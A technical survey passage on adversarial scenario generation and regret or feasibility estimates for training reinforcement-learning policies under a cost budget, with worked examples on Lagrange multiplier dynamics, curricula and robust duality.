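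The study mainly tests existing driving policies, but an appendix reports results for newly trained ones. In ordinary traffic in Town05, a policy trained against FREA's vehicles collided in 3 per cent of episodes, compared with 11 per cent after training in normal traffic and 17 per cent after training against the unguided adversary. In Town02, all three collided in about 40 per cent. When FREA's vehicles were the opponents, the policy trained against them did best on both maps, though familiarity gave it an advantage. It still collided in 31 per cent of episodes in Town05 and 73 per cent in Town02.

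*SaFeR* (2026) also learns the largest feasible region offline, but applies it as a constraint. A traffic model generates each vehicle's motion piece by piece, and the adversary replaces some pieces with more dangerous ones. The replacements must be likely under the traffic model and keep the tested car inside the region. The guarantee again depends on how accurately the region is estimated.

### Adjusting the strength of an attack

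A yes-or-no test treats a scenario that is barely feasible in the same way as an easy one. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit an attacker by degree. At every state, the attacker may disturb the observations or the physics only so far that a policy adapted to the attack could still earn at least

W + α (N − W)

where N is the best achievable reward without an attack, W is the best achievable reward under the strongest permitted attack, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If N is 100, W is 20 and α is 0.3, a reward of at least 44 must remain achievable. The attacker can therefore do a lot in open ground but has to be gentle on a narrow bridge that the agent must cross. With intermediate values of α, the method outperformed training with a fixed or randomly chosen attack strength.

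The same idea works for a cost budget, with the budget as the limit. Suppose the lowest achievable cost is 5 without an attack and 45 under the strongest one. With a budget of 25, the adversary may use half of that range. A fixed α would not keep every scenario feasible, because the share of the range that fits within the budget varies between scenarios.

### What each approach needs and how it errs

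| Approach | Information needed | If it treats an infeasible case as feasible | If it treats a feasible case as infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | A verdict on each finished scenario | The adversary may pick that scenario in every round | The policy never trains on that scenario |
| Penalty | A verdict on each scenario and a large enough penalty | A generator that learns may produce more scenarios like it | The generator learns to avoid that kind of scenario |
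| Switched objective | An estimate for every state during the episode | The adversary keeps attacking when there is no escape left | The adversary backs off early, and scenarios are too mild |

With a cost-maximising adversary, accepting an infeasible scenario is usually more harmful than rejecting a feasible one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate scenarios are infeasible and a filter misclassifies 2 per cent of each kind. It wrongly rejects 18 of the 900 feasible scenarios, which probably makes little difference unless they are the hardest ones. It also accepts 2 infeasible ones. If these have the highest costs, the adversary picks one of them in every round, and the filter does not help. A trainer should therefore prefer a test that rejects too much, such as an evaluator policy, to one that errs equally in both directions. It also makes sense to recheck any scenario that the adversary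 keeps choosing while the policy's cost there does not fall.

A constant penalty also works poorly for a generator that learns by small steps. A scenario just over the limit gets the same score as one far over it, so the score can't guide the generator back to feasible scenarios. FARR avoids this problem by picking scenarios at random. With a budget, the trainer could add the excess C_min(θ) − d to the penalty, so that the penalty shrinks as the generator approaches the limit.

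A switched objective works only if the adversary can still act after the episode begins. The blocked exit is infeasible from the first step, so there is nothing to switch, and a trainer whose adversary designs layouts needs a filter or a penalty. FREA's region would also need to change for a cost budget, because it describes states from which the car can avoid every violation. Under a budget, the condition for continuing to attack would be

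cost so far + lowest achievable future cost ≤ d

so the same position on the road could be feasible early in an episode and infeasible later.

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* looks for the largest set of scenarios in which one policy can always stay safe, and updates that set as the policy learns. It trains partly on scenarios that no policy has yet survived, in case they are feasible, and partly on scenarios that an earlier version of the policy solved but the current one handles badly. On hard start conditions in MuJoCo tasks, its policies were safe in over 50 per cent more of the scenarios than those of the best earlier method. The method has no reward to trade against safety and counts any violation as a failure, so a version for cost budgets would have to replace its test for a safe run with an estimate of expected cost.

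## Estimating regret and feasibility during training

Measuring regret exactly requires the policy with the highest reward, and testing feasibility exactly requires the policy with the lowest cost, but the trainer has neither. FARR trains a new evaluator for each scenario and FREA learns its feasible region from recorded driving, but most environment design methods use substitutes that need less computation. Researchers developed these substitutes for reward alone, so a trainer with a cost budget has to adapt them.

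### Substitutes for the best policy

PAIRED estimates regret by using its antagonist in place of the best policy. If the reward measurements are accurate, the estimate is too low by exactly the difference between the best policy's reward and the antagonist's. Mead and colleagues point out that the antagonist trains on the same scenarios as the protagonist, so it tends to fail at the same obstacles. In their tests, PAIRED did about as well as random selection on ordinary mazes but extremely poorly on mazes with a key. Probably neither agent had learned to use the key, so the estimated regret on those mazes was zero and the generator got no reward for building them.

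PLR relies instead on a critic V(s), which predicts the reward still to come from state s. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, proposed two ways to turn the critic's predictions into a regret estimate:

- **Positive value loss:** the average over all steps t of max(0, A_t)
- **Maximum Monte Carlo:** the average over all steps t of R_max − V(s_t)

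A_t is the advantage, which is how much better the episode went from step t onwards than the critic predicted. R_max is the highest total reward the policy has earned in the scenario. Positive value loss is heavily biased because it measures the policy against its own results, which may be poor. Using R_max avoids some of that bias, but only if at least one attempt went well. Both scores are still in use, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes them as the heuristics behind PLR and ACCEL, a variant of PLR that also makes small changes to stored scenarios.

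Mead and colleagues object that positive value loss is high when the policy does better than expected, whereas a hard scenario should make it do worse. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, measures how much the policy threw away. Without discounting, the estimate for a stretch of n steps starting at step t is:

[max over i from 0 to n of (reward in the first i steps + V(s_{t+i}))] − [reward in all n steps + V(s_{t+n})]

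The first bracket is the policy's highest expected reward at any point in the stretch, and the second is its expected reward at the end. The score averages this difference over stretches of different lengths and over all starting steps. If the critic is accurate and the environment is deterministic, the first bracket cannot exceed the best achievable reward, because some policy could reach that point and continue from there. A critic that overestimates reward can still give an unsolvable maze a high score, so the method sets the score to zero for any maze that the policy has never solved.

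In this invented example, the critic predicts 0.6 at the start of a two-step episode and 0.8 after the first step. The episode then ends with a reward of either 0.9 or 0. Every estimate extends to the end of the episode.

| Estimate | Policy succeeds | Policy fails, but has succeeded before | Policy fails and has never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive value loss | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
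| Maximised negative advantage | 0 | 0.8 | 0 (0.8 without the rule) |

The last substitute is learnability, which does not estimate regret. It is defined as p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in a scenario. It is zero when the policy always or never succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) justifies it as the chance of a successful attempt to learn from (p) multiplied by the room for improvement (1 − p).

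### How well the substitutes work

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the two older estimates give high scores to scenarios that the policy solves only some of the time. They took a policy trained with PLR to steer a simulated robot by lidar and collected 2,500 random layouts, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. Maximum Monte Carlo was not correlated with learnability and was only slightly correlated with success rate. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with learnability, but it was so noisy that many layouts the robot had already mastered also scored highly. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the critic, which has to predict rewards from a very partial view of the layout.

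As a result, the policies spent much of their training on scenarios they could already solve. Averaged over training, the scenarios that PLR stored had a learnability of 0.01 to 0.02 and a success rate of about 85 per cent. For ACCEL, the success rate was 94 to 97 per cent.

Their alternative, sampling for learnability, periodically runs the current policy on thousands of random scenarios and trains it on those with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). In some tasks, it also mixes in fresh random scenarios. The selected scenarios had an average learnability of 0.22 and a success rate of 59 per cent. To test robustness, the researchers ran each final policy on 10,000 random solvable layouts, then reran it on the ones where it did worst. Sampling for learnability did best on these worst cases in the robot task and in ordinary mazes, with ten training runs each, although average success rates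 were similar across methods.

The researchers also scored layouts by 1 − p, which is close to true regret if every layout is solvable. Selecting layouts by this score matched sampling for learnability when they restricted the choice to solvable layouts, but did badly without that restriction because the score favoured unsolvable ones.

Mead and colleagues ran their maze comparison with all of these scores and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs.

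| Selection method and score | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, maximised negative advantage | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 86% | 72% | 51% |
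| ACCEL, maximised negative advantage | 91% | 90% | 21% |

Maximised negative advantage was the best score in both kinds of maze, but with ACCEL it did much worse than maximum Monte Carlo on Sokoban. Of the three environments, Sokoban is the closest to a search in which most candidates are infeasible, because a single unreachable box makes a puzzle impossible. Sampling for learnability almost failed there. One likely reason is that it starts each search from new random puzzles, nearly all of which have a success rate of zero, while PLR and ACCEL build up a store of useful ones.

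The choice of score matters even more when a generator learns to maximise it. Mead and colleagues trained their maze generator on each of the three regret estimates. The two older estimates produced policies that were usually worse than those trained on random mazes, and at best as good.

### Adapting the estimates to a budget

No published experiment seems to have tested these estimates with a separate cost budget, so the versions here are derived from the formulas.

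The three that use a critic need one critic for reward and another for cost. The trainer combines their predictions at the current λ:

V(s) = V_reward(s) − λ V_cost(s)

A single critic trained on the combined quantity would be out of date whenever λ changed. With two critics, the trainer can recalculate the scores of stored scenarios at the new λ without running new episodes, although the critics' predictions still become outdated as the policy changes.

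For positive value loss, the trainer should combine the reward and cost advantages before clipping at zero. Suppose an episode earned 2 more reward and incurred 1 less cost than predicted, so its cost advantage is −1. At λ = 3 the combined advantage is 2 − 3 × (−1) = 5. Clipping each advantage first would give 2 and ignore the lower cost.

Maximum Monte Carlo has to store more than one past result, because the best past episode depends on λ. If the policy has tried both routes at the tempting shortcut, the stored (reward, cost) pairs are (6, 1) and (12, 5). The second is better at λ = 1 (7 against 5), and the first is better at λ = 2 (4 against 2). The trainer therefore has to store every pair that no other pair beats on both reward and cost. Cost also usually builds up during an episode, and V(s_t) predicts only what remains, so the comparison should use the prediction at the start. Jiang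 and colleagues did the same in their car-racing task, where reward arrives throughout the episode.

Maximised negative advantage only needs to use r − λc instead of the reward r at each step, together with the combined critic. Its rule for unsolved mazes becomes one that gives a scenario a score of zero until the policy has met the budget in that scenario.

Yuan and colleagues note that scores based on a critic inherit the critic's errors. The cost critic adds its own errors, which are multiplied by λ, so at λ = 10, underestimating a cost by 1 unit has the same effect as overestimating a reward by 10.

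An antagonist trained on r − λc can estimate Lagrangian regret, but it can't reliably test whether a scenario is feasible. In the tempting shortcut scenario with λ = 1, even a perfect antagonist takes the fast route, which makes the scenario look infeasible. The feasibility test needs a separate evaluator trained only to lower its cost.

### The share of episodes within budget

The most direct way to adapt learnability is to define p as the share of episodes in which total cost stays within d. This definition suits a limit on how often an episode may exceed the budget, but it can be badly misleading when the budget limits expected cost. The table shows three scenarios with d = 25.

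| Cost of the policy's episodes | Mean cost | Share within budget, p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in six episodes out of ten, otherwise 0 | 18 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 24 in nine episodes out of ten, otherwise 100 | 31.6 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Always 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The policy meets its budget in the first scenario, even though most episodes exceed 25. This scenario still has almost the highest possible learnability, while the other two, where the policy violates the budget, score much lower. In the third, the policy exceeds the budget by only one unit, but the never-met rule would exclude the scenario as if it were impossible.

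A better version measures p as the share of episode groups whose average cost is within budget. With groups of 20, p in the first scenario rises to about 0.98 and its learnability falls to 0.02. However, each observation then takes 20 episodes.

Inconsistent results may also come from the scenario rather than the policy, and grouping doesn't solve this problem. If an unavoidable gust causes failure in one episode out of ten, p stays at 0.9 and learnability at 0.09, even though the policy has nothing to learn. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that the regret estimates can similarly overemphasise tasks where the agent does badly by chance. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. For other tasks they suggest using the variance of rewards, but the gust would make the variance of costs high too.

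### When feasible scenarios look infeasible

A weak antagonist or evaluator makes feasible scenarios look infeasible. If it misses the patient option in the narrow gap and, like the policy, squeezes through at cost 4, the gap appears to have no regret and no way to meet the budget. The trainer then drops the scenario the policy most needs. The mistake tends to last, because an antagonist that never trains in the gap has little chance to find the patient option later.

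The never-met rule wrongly excludes many feasible scenarios early in training. Suppose an untrained policy has a 1 per cent chance of staying within budget in an episode of a typical feasible scenario. After five episodes per scenario, the rule still excludes 95 per cent of those scenarios. Reducing that to 5 per cent would take about 300 episodes per scenario. The rule excludes far fewer scenarios where an untrained policy barely moves and so incurs little cost, but there it also tells us little about whether the task can be done safely.

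The policy may also fail a feasible scenario because its objective rewards other behaviour more. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, found this in a survival game where a language model writes new scenarios, each with its own goal. The agent collected easy rewards and ignored the goal, which made the scenario look too hard. They fixed this by adding a large bonus for reaching the goal. Under a budget, a low λ causes the same problem. At λ = 1, a policy that maximises its Lagrangian always takes the fast route at the tempting shortcut and never meets the budget, so a feasible scenario is excluded.

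*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* proposes feasibility-guided exploration, which trains a classifier to predict whether a scenario is feasible. In a deterministic simulator, one safe episode proves that a scenario is feasible, but an unsafe episode may just mean that the policy is not good enough yet. The method therefore trains the classifier on all scenarios that any earlier version of the policy kept safe, which are always labelled feasible, and on recent episodes, which are labelled by their results.

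If a listed scenario is equally common in both sources, the ideal classifier's estimate for it is (1 + p)/2, where p is now the chance that the current policy stays safe there. The estimate is therefore at least 0.5, even if the current policy always fails. An infeasible scenario never joins the list and gets an estimate of 0. A real classifier only approximates these values, and the argument does not hold when costs are random, because a single low-cost episode does not prove that the expected cost is low.

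### When infeasible scenarios look feasible

Underestimating the lowest achievable cost causes the opposite error. Suppose a cost critic estimates it as 1 in the blocked exit, when it is actually 8. The scenario then passes the feasibility test for a budget of 1, and an adversary that maximises cost among feasible scenarios picks it in every round. Lagrangian regret fails too, because at λ = 2 the seven units of cost wrongly counted as avoidable produce a regret of 14, compared with 4 in the narrow gap. Training cannot reduce the policy's cost in the blocked exit.

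Luck can cause the same error without a critic. Suppose the best possible policy has a cost of 40 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest. The lowest achievable expected cost is then 4, so a budget of 2 is infeasible. The best single episode recorded will almost certainly have a cost of 0, so maximum Monte Carlo treats the whole cost as avoidable. A five-episode average is also more likely than not to miss the bad outcome.

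### Which error matters more for safety

Losing a few feasible scenarios at random does little damage, but the estimates here exclude the ones that are hardest for the policy and its substitutes, where a deployed policy is most likely to exceed its budget.

The two errors also differ in how easily a trainer can notice them. An infeasible scenario that passes the feasibility test soon stands out, because the adversary keeps choosing it and the policy's cost there doesn't fall. A feasible scenario that fails the test disappears from training. If the trainer uses the same labels to choose evaluation scenarios, it disappears from the final evaluation too, and the policy looks safer than it is. Wrongly excluding feasible scenarios is therefore the more serious error for the safety of the deployed policy, as long as someone is watching for the other one.

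### Rechecking excluded scenarios

A strict test is much less risky if exclusion is temporary. PLR already has a mechanism for revisiting stored scenarios, which Mitsides and colleagues also use:

probability of picking θ = (1 − τ) × (share based on score) + τ × (share based on time since θ was last picked)

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1, which Mead and colleagues set to 0.3 for PLR. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes the second term as protection against outdated regret estimates. But that term covers only stored scenarios. PLR stores the scenarios with the highest scores and soon drops any that score zero, so the trainer has to keep a separate list of exclusions.

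Rechecking an excluded scenario works because skills carry over between scenarios. If training elsewhere raises the policy's chance of meeting the budget in that scenario from 1 to 30 per cent per episode, five new episodes have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. Such tests can be quick. In the mazes of Rutherford and colleagues, running the policy on thousands of random scenarios took 2.2 seconds per round, compared with 35 seconds for training, though their simulator ran thousands of episodes in parallel.

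Feasibility-guided exploration goes further than rechecking and draws 88 per cent of its training episodes from apparently infeasible scenarios, 10 per cent from previously solved ones that need more practice, and 2 per cent from the original distribution. In one task, a hopping robot had to recover from a small gap between two platforms. The method eventually concentrated a third of its episodes on the gap, and the policy learned to survive there. On a driving task, removing the apparently infeasible scenarios from the mixture greatly reduced the number of hard cases the policy could handle.

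That share is probably too high for a trainer with a cost budget, because many of the episodes may be in scenarios that really are infeasible. In a toy task from the same paper, random sampling gives an easy start 90 per cent of the time, an infeasible one 9.99 per cent and a hard but feasible one 0.01 per cent. Once the policy has mastered the easy starts, only one in a thousand of the remaining draws is worth training on. The method still draws the hard start about nine times as often as random sampling does. The researchers also combined the method with a multiplier-based algorithm on this task, where the policy had to use as little control effort as possible without ever failing. This achieved better combinations of effort and safety than random sampling with the same algorithm.

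When costs are random, every recheck also gives an infeasible scenario another chance to pass by luck. In the example with a lowest achievable cost of 4 and a budget of 2, the scenario would pass at least one of three separate five-episode checks 93 per cent of the time. A trainer can use the short check only to nominate scenarios, then run a longer one on new episodes before readmitting any. With 50 new episodes, the chance of wrongly readmitting this scenario is about 11 per cent.

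## How the adversary changes the cost multiplier and the measured average cost

Most of the calculations so far held the multiplier λ fixed while the adversary searched. In training, λ changes after every batch of episodes, based on the policy's cost in the adversary's scenarios. A badly chosen scenario therefore wastes an episode and also changes the weight on cost in every other scenario.

### Three coupled updates

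Each round of training updates the policy, the multiplier and the adversary, and each update changes what the other two respond to. Suppose the adversary maximises expected cost and keeps choosing the blocked exit, where the policy's cost is 8 and cannot be reduced. With a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the multiplier λ rises by 0.1 × (8 − 1) = 0.7 per update and reaches 70 after 100 updates.

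The damage appears when the policy trains in any other scenario, where it can give up options that are within the budget. Suppose it can also stand still, for no reward and no cost, in every scenario except the blocked exit. The safe route at the shortcut earns 6 at a cost of 1, so standing still has the higher Lagrangian once λ passes 6, which takes nine updates. In the narrow gap, standing still is better from λ = 5. At λ = 70, the policy would stand still even on a clear road that had a 15 per cent chance of one unit of cost, because the expected penalty of 70 × 0.15 = 10.5 outweighs the reward of 10.

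λ recovers slowly because cost cannot fall below zero, which limits the drop in λ to at most 0.1 per update. If the adversary stopped choosing the blocked exit, lowering λ from 70 to 5 would take 650 updates at zero cost.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the standard multiplier update as integral control, because λ is a running total of past errors. Even without an adversary, this total lags behind the policy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, and one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy over-cautious. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current error and another for its rate of change, which dampen the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller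 that also estimates and compensates for disturbances.

These controllers address oscillation, but the blocked exit causes a constant error of 7. The rate-of-change term is then zero, the current-error term is constant, and the running total still grows by 0.7 per update. An adversary can also distort the rate-of-change term by switching from the clear road to the blocked exit. The measured cost then jumps from 0 to 8, and the controller responds as if the policy had become less safe.

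### When the adversary's score contains λ

An adversary that maximises expected cost affects the cost multiplier λ, but λ affects the adversary's choices only through the policy. If the adversary maximises Lagrangian regret instead, λ is also part of its score, which creates a second feedback loop.

If λ drifts down to 1.4 when a policy already makes the best choice within the budget in every scenario, the fast route at the shortcut has the higher Lagrangian. The policy then has a regret of 0.4 there, so the adversary picks that scenario. The policy learns the fast route, its cost rises to 5, and λ goes up by 0.4 to 1.8. The safe route is now better again, but the policy needs time to relearn it, and λ rises by another 0.4 with each update until then. If relearning takes ten updates, λ reaches 5.8.

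At that value, standing still scores higher than the patient option in the narrow gap, so the policy has a regret of 0.8 for crossing the gap safely. The adversary therefore picks the gap and trains the policy to stop there, even though crossing is within the budget. Bossens and Nitanda restart the policy's step-size schedule when their adversary makes a similarly abrupt change.

Both λ and the score can grow without limit when each scenario is feasible alone but no single policy is feasible in all of them. A policy that cannot stop has an expected cost of at least 2 at one of the two forks with a hidden hazard, and a regret of at least 2λ there. The adversary picks that fork, and λ rises by at least 0.1. This raises the regret at the fork by at least 0.2, so the adversary favors it even more next time.

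### Training averages and deployment averages

Suppose that 90 per cent of deployments are clear roads, 8 per cent are tempting shortcuts, 1.5 per cent are narrow gaps and 0.5 per cent are blocked exits. With the costs from the original table, the policy's average cost in deployment is

0.08 × 1 + 0.015 × 4 + 0.005 × 8 = 0.18

which is well within a budget of 1. The adversary's sample, all blocked exits, shows an average of 8. If the budget applies to the deployment average, λ should be falling, but the training data make it rise.

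This can happen even if the adversary does not choose the blocked exit every time. A scenario with an unavoidable cost of 8 uses up an average budget of 1 when it makes up 12.5 per cent of episodes, even if every other episode has zero cost. Above that share, no policy can meet the budget on the training mixture, and λ grows without limit.

λ can also end up too low. An adversary that maximises reward regret against a comparator within the budget picks the clear road, where the cost is 0. Six such updates lower λ from 2 to 1.4, and the policy then takes the fast route at the shortcut.

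Weighting each training episode by how common its scenario is in deployment relative to training can correct the measured average cost, but only if the adversary picks every scenario at least some of the time. If it picks only blocked exits, the weighted average is 0.005 × 8 = 0.04 instead of 0.18.

A more reliable method is to run separate episodes on scenarios drawn from the deployment distribution and use only those to update λ. Some environment design methods already collect suitable data. For example, the version of PLR in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* trains only on stored scenarios and runs the policy on newly drawn scenarios just to score them. If the newly drawn scenarios come from the deployment distribution, the trainer can use their costs to update λ without extra episodes. The estimates will be right on average but noisy, since a batch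 of 100 episodes has a 61 per cent chance of containing no blocked exit.

This correction is appropriate only if the budget applies to the deployment average. In the example, λ would fall to zero, because even a policy that ignored cost would average only 0.5. That policy would take the fast route at every shortcut and squeeze through every gap. At λ = 0, even an adversary that found all the dangerous scenarios would not make the policy safer, because cost would have no weight in training. A designer who wants the budget to hold in every scenario needs a multiplier that responds to the costly ones.

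### Correcting what the policy learns

An adversary can distort the policy as well as the multiplier. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this curriculum-induced covariate shift. It arises when the adversary controls something the policy cannot observe, such as black ice. If ice is common in training, the policy learns to drive as though any road might be icy, and then drives too slowly in deployment, where ice is rare.

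The simplest remedy, naive grounding, draws the hidden features from their deployment distribution and lets the adversary choose only the rest. The policy then gets little practice on ice. The paper's own method, SAMPLR, lets the adversary choose the ice too, but changes what the policy learns from each step:

1. The policy drives on the adversary's track and chooses an action from what it has observed.
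2. A second simulator copies the car's exact state and redraws the ice from the deployment distribution, given everything observed so far.
3. The second simulator carries out the action, and the policy learns from the resulting reward and next state.

The policy therefore trains on unusual situations but learns the best response for real ice rates. The researchers tested this on Formula 1 tracks, with ten training runs per method. In the deployment mix, about 6 per cent of the track is icy on average.

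| Ice on the track | Random tracks | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding on the deployment mix and earned more reward than every other method on icier tracks. Plain PLR did worst in every row. It trained the policy on less ice than random selection did, so too much ice was not the cause. PLR probably selected less ice because more reward is available on dry tracks, which makes regret larger there.

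SAMPLR requires a known deployment distribution and a simulator that can be reset to any state. The experiment also gave it a perfect second simulator, so the results don't show how well it would work with a learned one.

The paper shows that a shift in features the policy can fully observe does not change the best policy, provided that training still includes every case. This holds when the objective is reward alone, but not under an average cost budget. If blocked exits are too common in training, λ rises and changes the policy's behaviour on every other road, even if the policy can observe that an exit is blocked. A trainer would therefore need to correct λ as well as the policy's learning steps.

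### Limiting the multiplier

The table compares several remedies for the blocked exit. It shows λ after 100 updates, starting from zero and assuming that the policy's costs stay the same.

| Method | λ after 100 updates |
|---|---|
| Update λ on the adversary's scenarios | 70 |
| Update λ only on deployment-like scenarios | 0 |
| Keep one λ per scenario | 70 at the blocked exit, 0 elsewhere |
| Cap λ at 12 | 12 |
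| Raise the adversary's share of episodes steadily from 0 to 100% | 32 |
| Tighten the budget steadily from 8 to 1 | 35 |

Separate multipliers stop one scenario from changing the weight on cost in another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a constraint applies to every state, a single multiplier tends to make the policy over-cautious in safe states and still unsafe in hazardous ones. Because there are too many states to list, the researchers train a neural network to output a multiplier for each. But a high multiplier can spread from a hazard to safe states nearby, and as the policy visits new states, the network can lose the penalty it learned for old ones that are still dangerous.

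Their fix adds a penalty on the squared violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting, and trains the network towards calculated target values. They report better safety and reward than existing methods, but did not test the fix with an adversary. An adversary would probably make forgetting worse, since it can stop generating a whole class of scenarios at once.

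A separate multiplier can also help identify infeasible scenarios. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning a car's motion, treats a multiplier above a set threshold as infinite, which marks the state as infeasible. The multiplier for the blocked exit would exceed a threshold of 20 after 29 updates. But the multiplier for the narrow gap would also exceed it after 67 updates if the policy had not learned the patient option by then.

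Capping λ is simpler, and theory gives some guidance on where to set the cap. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and M and some policy's cost is ξ below the budget. In an ordinary constrained problem, the best multiplier is at most M/ξ, because at any higher value that policy's Lagrangian would exceed the best possible reward. With M = 12 and a policy that can stand still (ξ = 1), the limit is 12. At λ = 12 the policy would still not enter the gap, but after the adversary switched to other scenarios, λ would fall to 5 in 70 updates, compared with 650 updates if it started at 70.

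Gradually raising the adversary's share of episodes gives the policy time to learn before λ builds up. This works well for avoidable costs, and Bossens's gradually learned adversary has a similar advantage. For the blocked exit, it only delays the problem. If the remaining episodes follow the deployment distribution and average a cost of 0.18, λ starts to rise once the adversary's share passes 10.5 per cent.

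Ganguly and colleagues avoid the build-up by fixing the weight at a high value and penalising only the cost above the budget. Applied to each scenario separately with a weight of 30, this method would lead to the right choice in all three feasible scenarios. At the shortcut, the safe route would keep its full value of 6 because it incurs no penalty, while the fast route would be worth 12 − 30 × 4 = −108. The blocked exit would still waste training episodes but would not affect the weight elsewhere. However, the trainer needs a reliable estimate of expected cost in each scenario, because the penalty applies only when that cost exceeds the budget.

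### Starting from an easier budget

In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) keep the scenarios unchanged and begin training with a looser budget. In one example, the agent must cross five river tiles on a grid to reach its goal, and each tile uses one unit of a budget of 5. When they trained two standard algorithms on that budget from the start, the agent never left its starting position. Both algorithms learned to cross when the budget began higher and tightened on a fixed schedule.

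A second grid shows the risk of fixed schedules. The budget is 1, and the agent can reach the goal by walking around the river. The agent found this detour when trained directly, but with fixed schedules it learned to cross the water while that was allowed and kept crossing after the budget tightened. Both algorithms found the detour with an adaptive schedule, which tightens the budget only after reward and cost have settled and the policy meets the current limit. If the policy's cost settles above the limit, the method adds random noise to the policy's actions to encourage exploration.

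The researchers also tested three Safety Gym tasks with a simulated car, training for 10 million steps and using the final budget for the last 5 per cent of training. The table shows how much more reward these policies earned than policies trained on the final budget throughout, as a range over the three tasks.

| How the budget tightened | Multiplier-based algorithm | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential schedule | 10–300% | 3–30% |
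| Linear schedule | 20–600% | 5–60% |
| Cosine schedule | 20–400% | 10–40% |
| Adaptive schedule | 40–900% | 15–80% |

The policies trained with a multiplier also met the final budget. Those trained with CPO exceeded it, as CPO did without a schedule.

None of these tests involved an adversary. If an adversary keeps choosing the blocked exit, lowering the budget linearly from 8 to 1 halves the growth of λ over the first 100 updates, but afterwards λ rises by 0.7 per update as before. The adaptive schedule would get stuck just below a budget of 8, adding noise to a policy that cannot improve. λ would stay low, but the policy would never train on the real budget.

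*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* avoids this by setting a separate budget for each task. The method has no multiplier, and an episode earns its reward only if its own cost is within the budget. For each task, the teacher picks the tightest budget, no tighter than the final one, at which the policy's recent episodes would still earn an average reward of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It calculates this from stored episodes, so it needs no extra ones. In the paper's binary tree of depth H, the number of episodes needed for training grows roughly as H³, compared with 2^H when training on the final budget from the start.

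Per-task budgets would suit an adversary that sometimes picks infeasible scenarios. The budget at the blocked exit could stay at 8 while the others tightened to 1, so a multiplier update using these budgets would add 8 − 8 = 0 there. The same rule could be too lenient in the narrow gap. If every recorded attempt had a cost of 4, the budget would stay at 4 and nothing would push the policy towards the patient option. The approach therefore depends on the policy sometimes trying lower-cost behaviour. Nobody seems to have combined it with a scenario adversary.

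### Duality when the adversary controls the dynamics

Even with a well-behaved multiplier, training may be unable to find the best policy. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a favourable result for problems without a cost budget. If the adversary can choose the next-state probabilities separately for each state and action, the game between policy and adversary has the same value whichever moves first.

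Ma and colleagues showed with a counterexample that strong duality between policy and multiplier can fail when there is a budget. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*. In an ordinary constrained problem, strong duality holds if some policy meets the budget with a margin, because the set of possible behaviours (how often a policy visits each state and takes each action) is convex. When each policy faces its own worst-case dynamics, that set may no longer be convex, so a margin no longer guarantees strong duality.

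Strong duality also depends on which policies the trainer allows, and Ma and colleagues mention an earlier proof that it holds for a different set of policies. If the agent may draw one of several policies at random at the start of each episode, as in FARR, its expected reward and cost in every scenario are weighted averages of the individual policies' values. This makes the problem convex again, so strong duality holds if there is a margin. The Lagrangian must still use separate worst cases for reward and cost, and a single adversary that maximises a weighted sum does not provide them.

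Other recent methods don't use a multiplier. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues improves the worst-case constraint value whenever a constraint is violated, improves reward otherwise, and keeps the best compliant policy found so far. Its error shrinks as 1/√T over T updates, but only down to a level proportional to how much the adversary can change the transition probabilities. Ma and colleagues added this limit after a public review discussion exposed a mistake in their first proof. An adversary that can put a wall across a corridor can change these probabilities as much as possible, so the guarantee has little value in that case.

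Satheesh and colleagues minimise the larger of two quantities: the main objective (such as lost reward) divided by a large constant, and the worst constraint violation plus a small safety margin. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples if some policy meets the constraints with slack, and 64 times as many otherwise. For constrained problems without an adversary, the best comparable method they list needs only 4 times as many.

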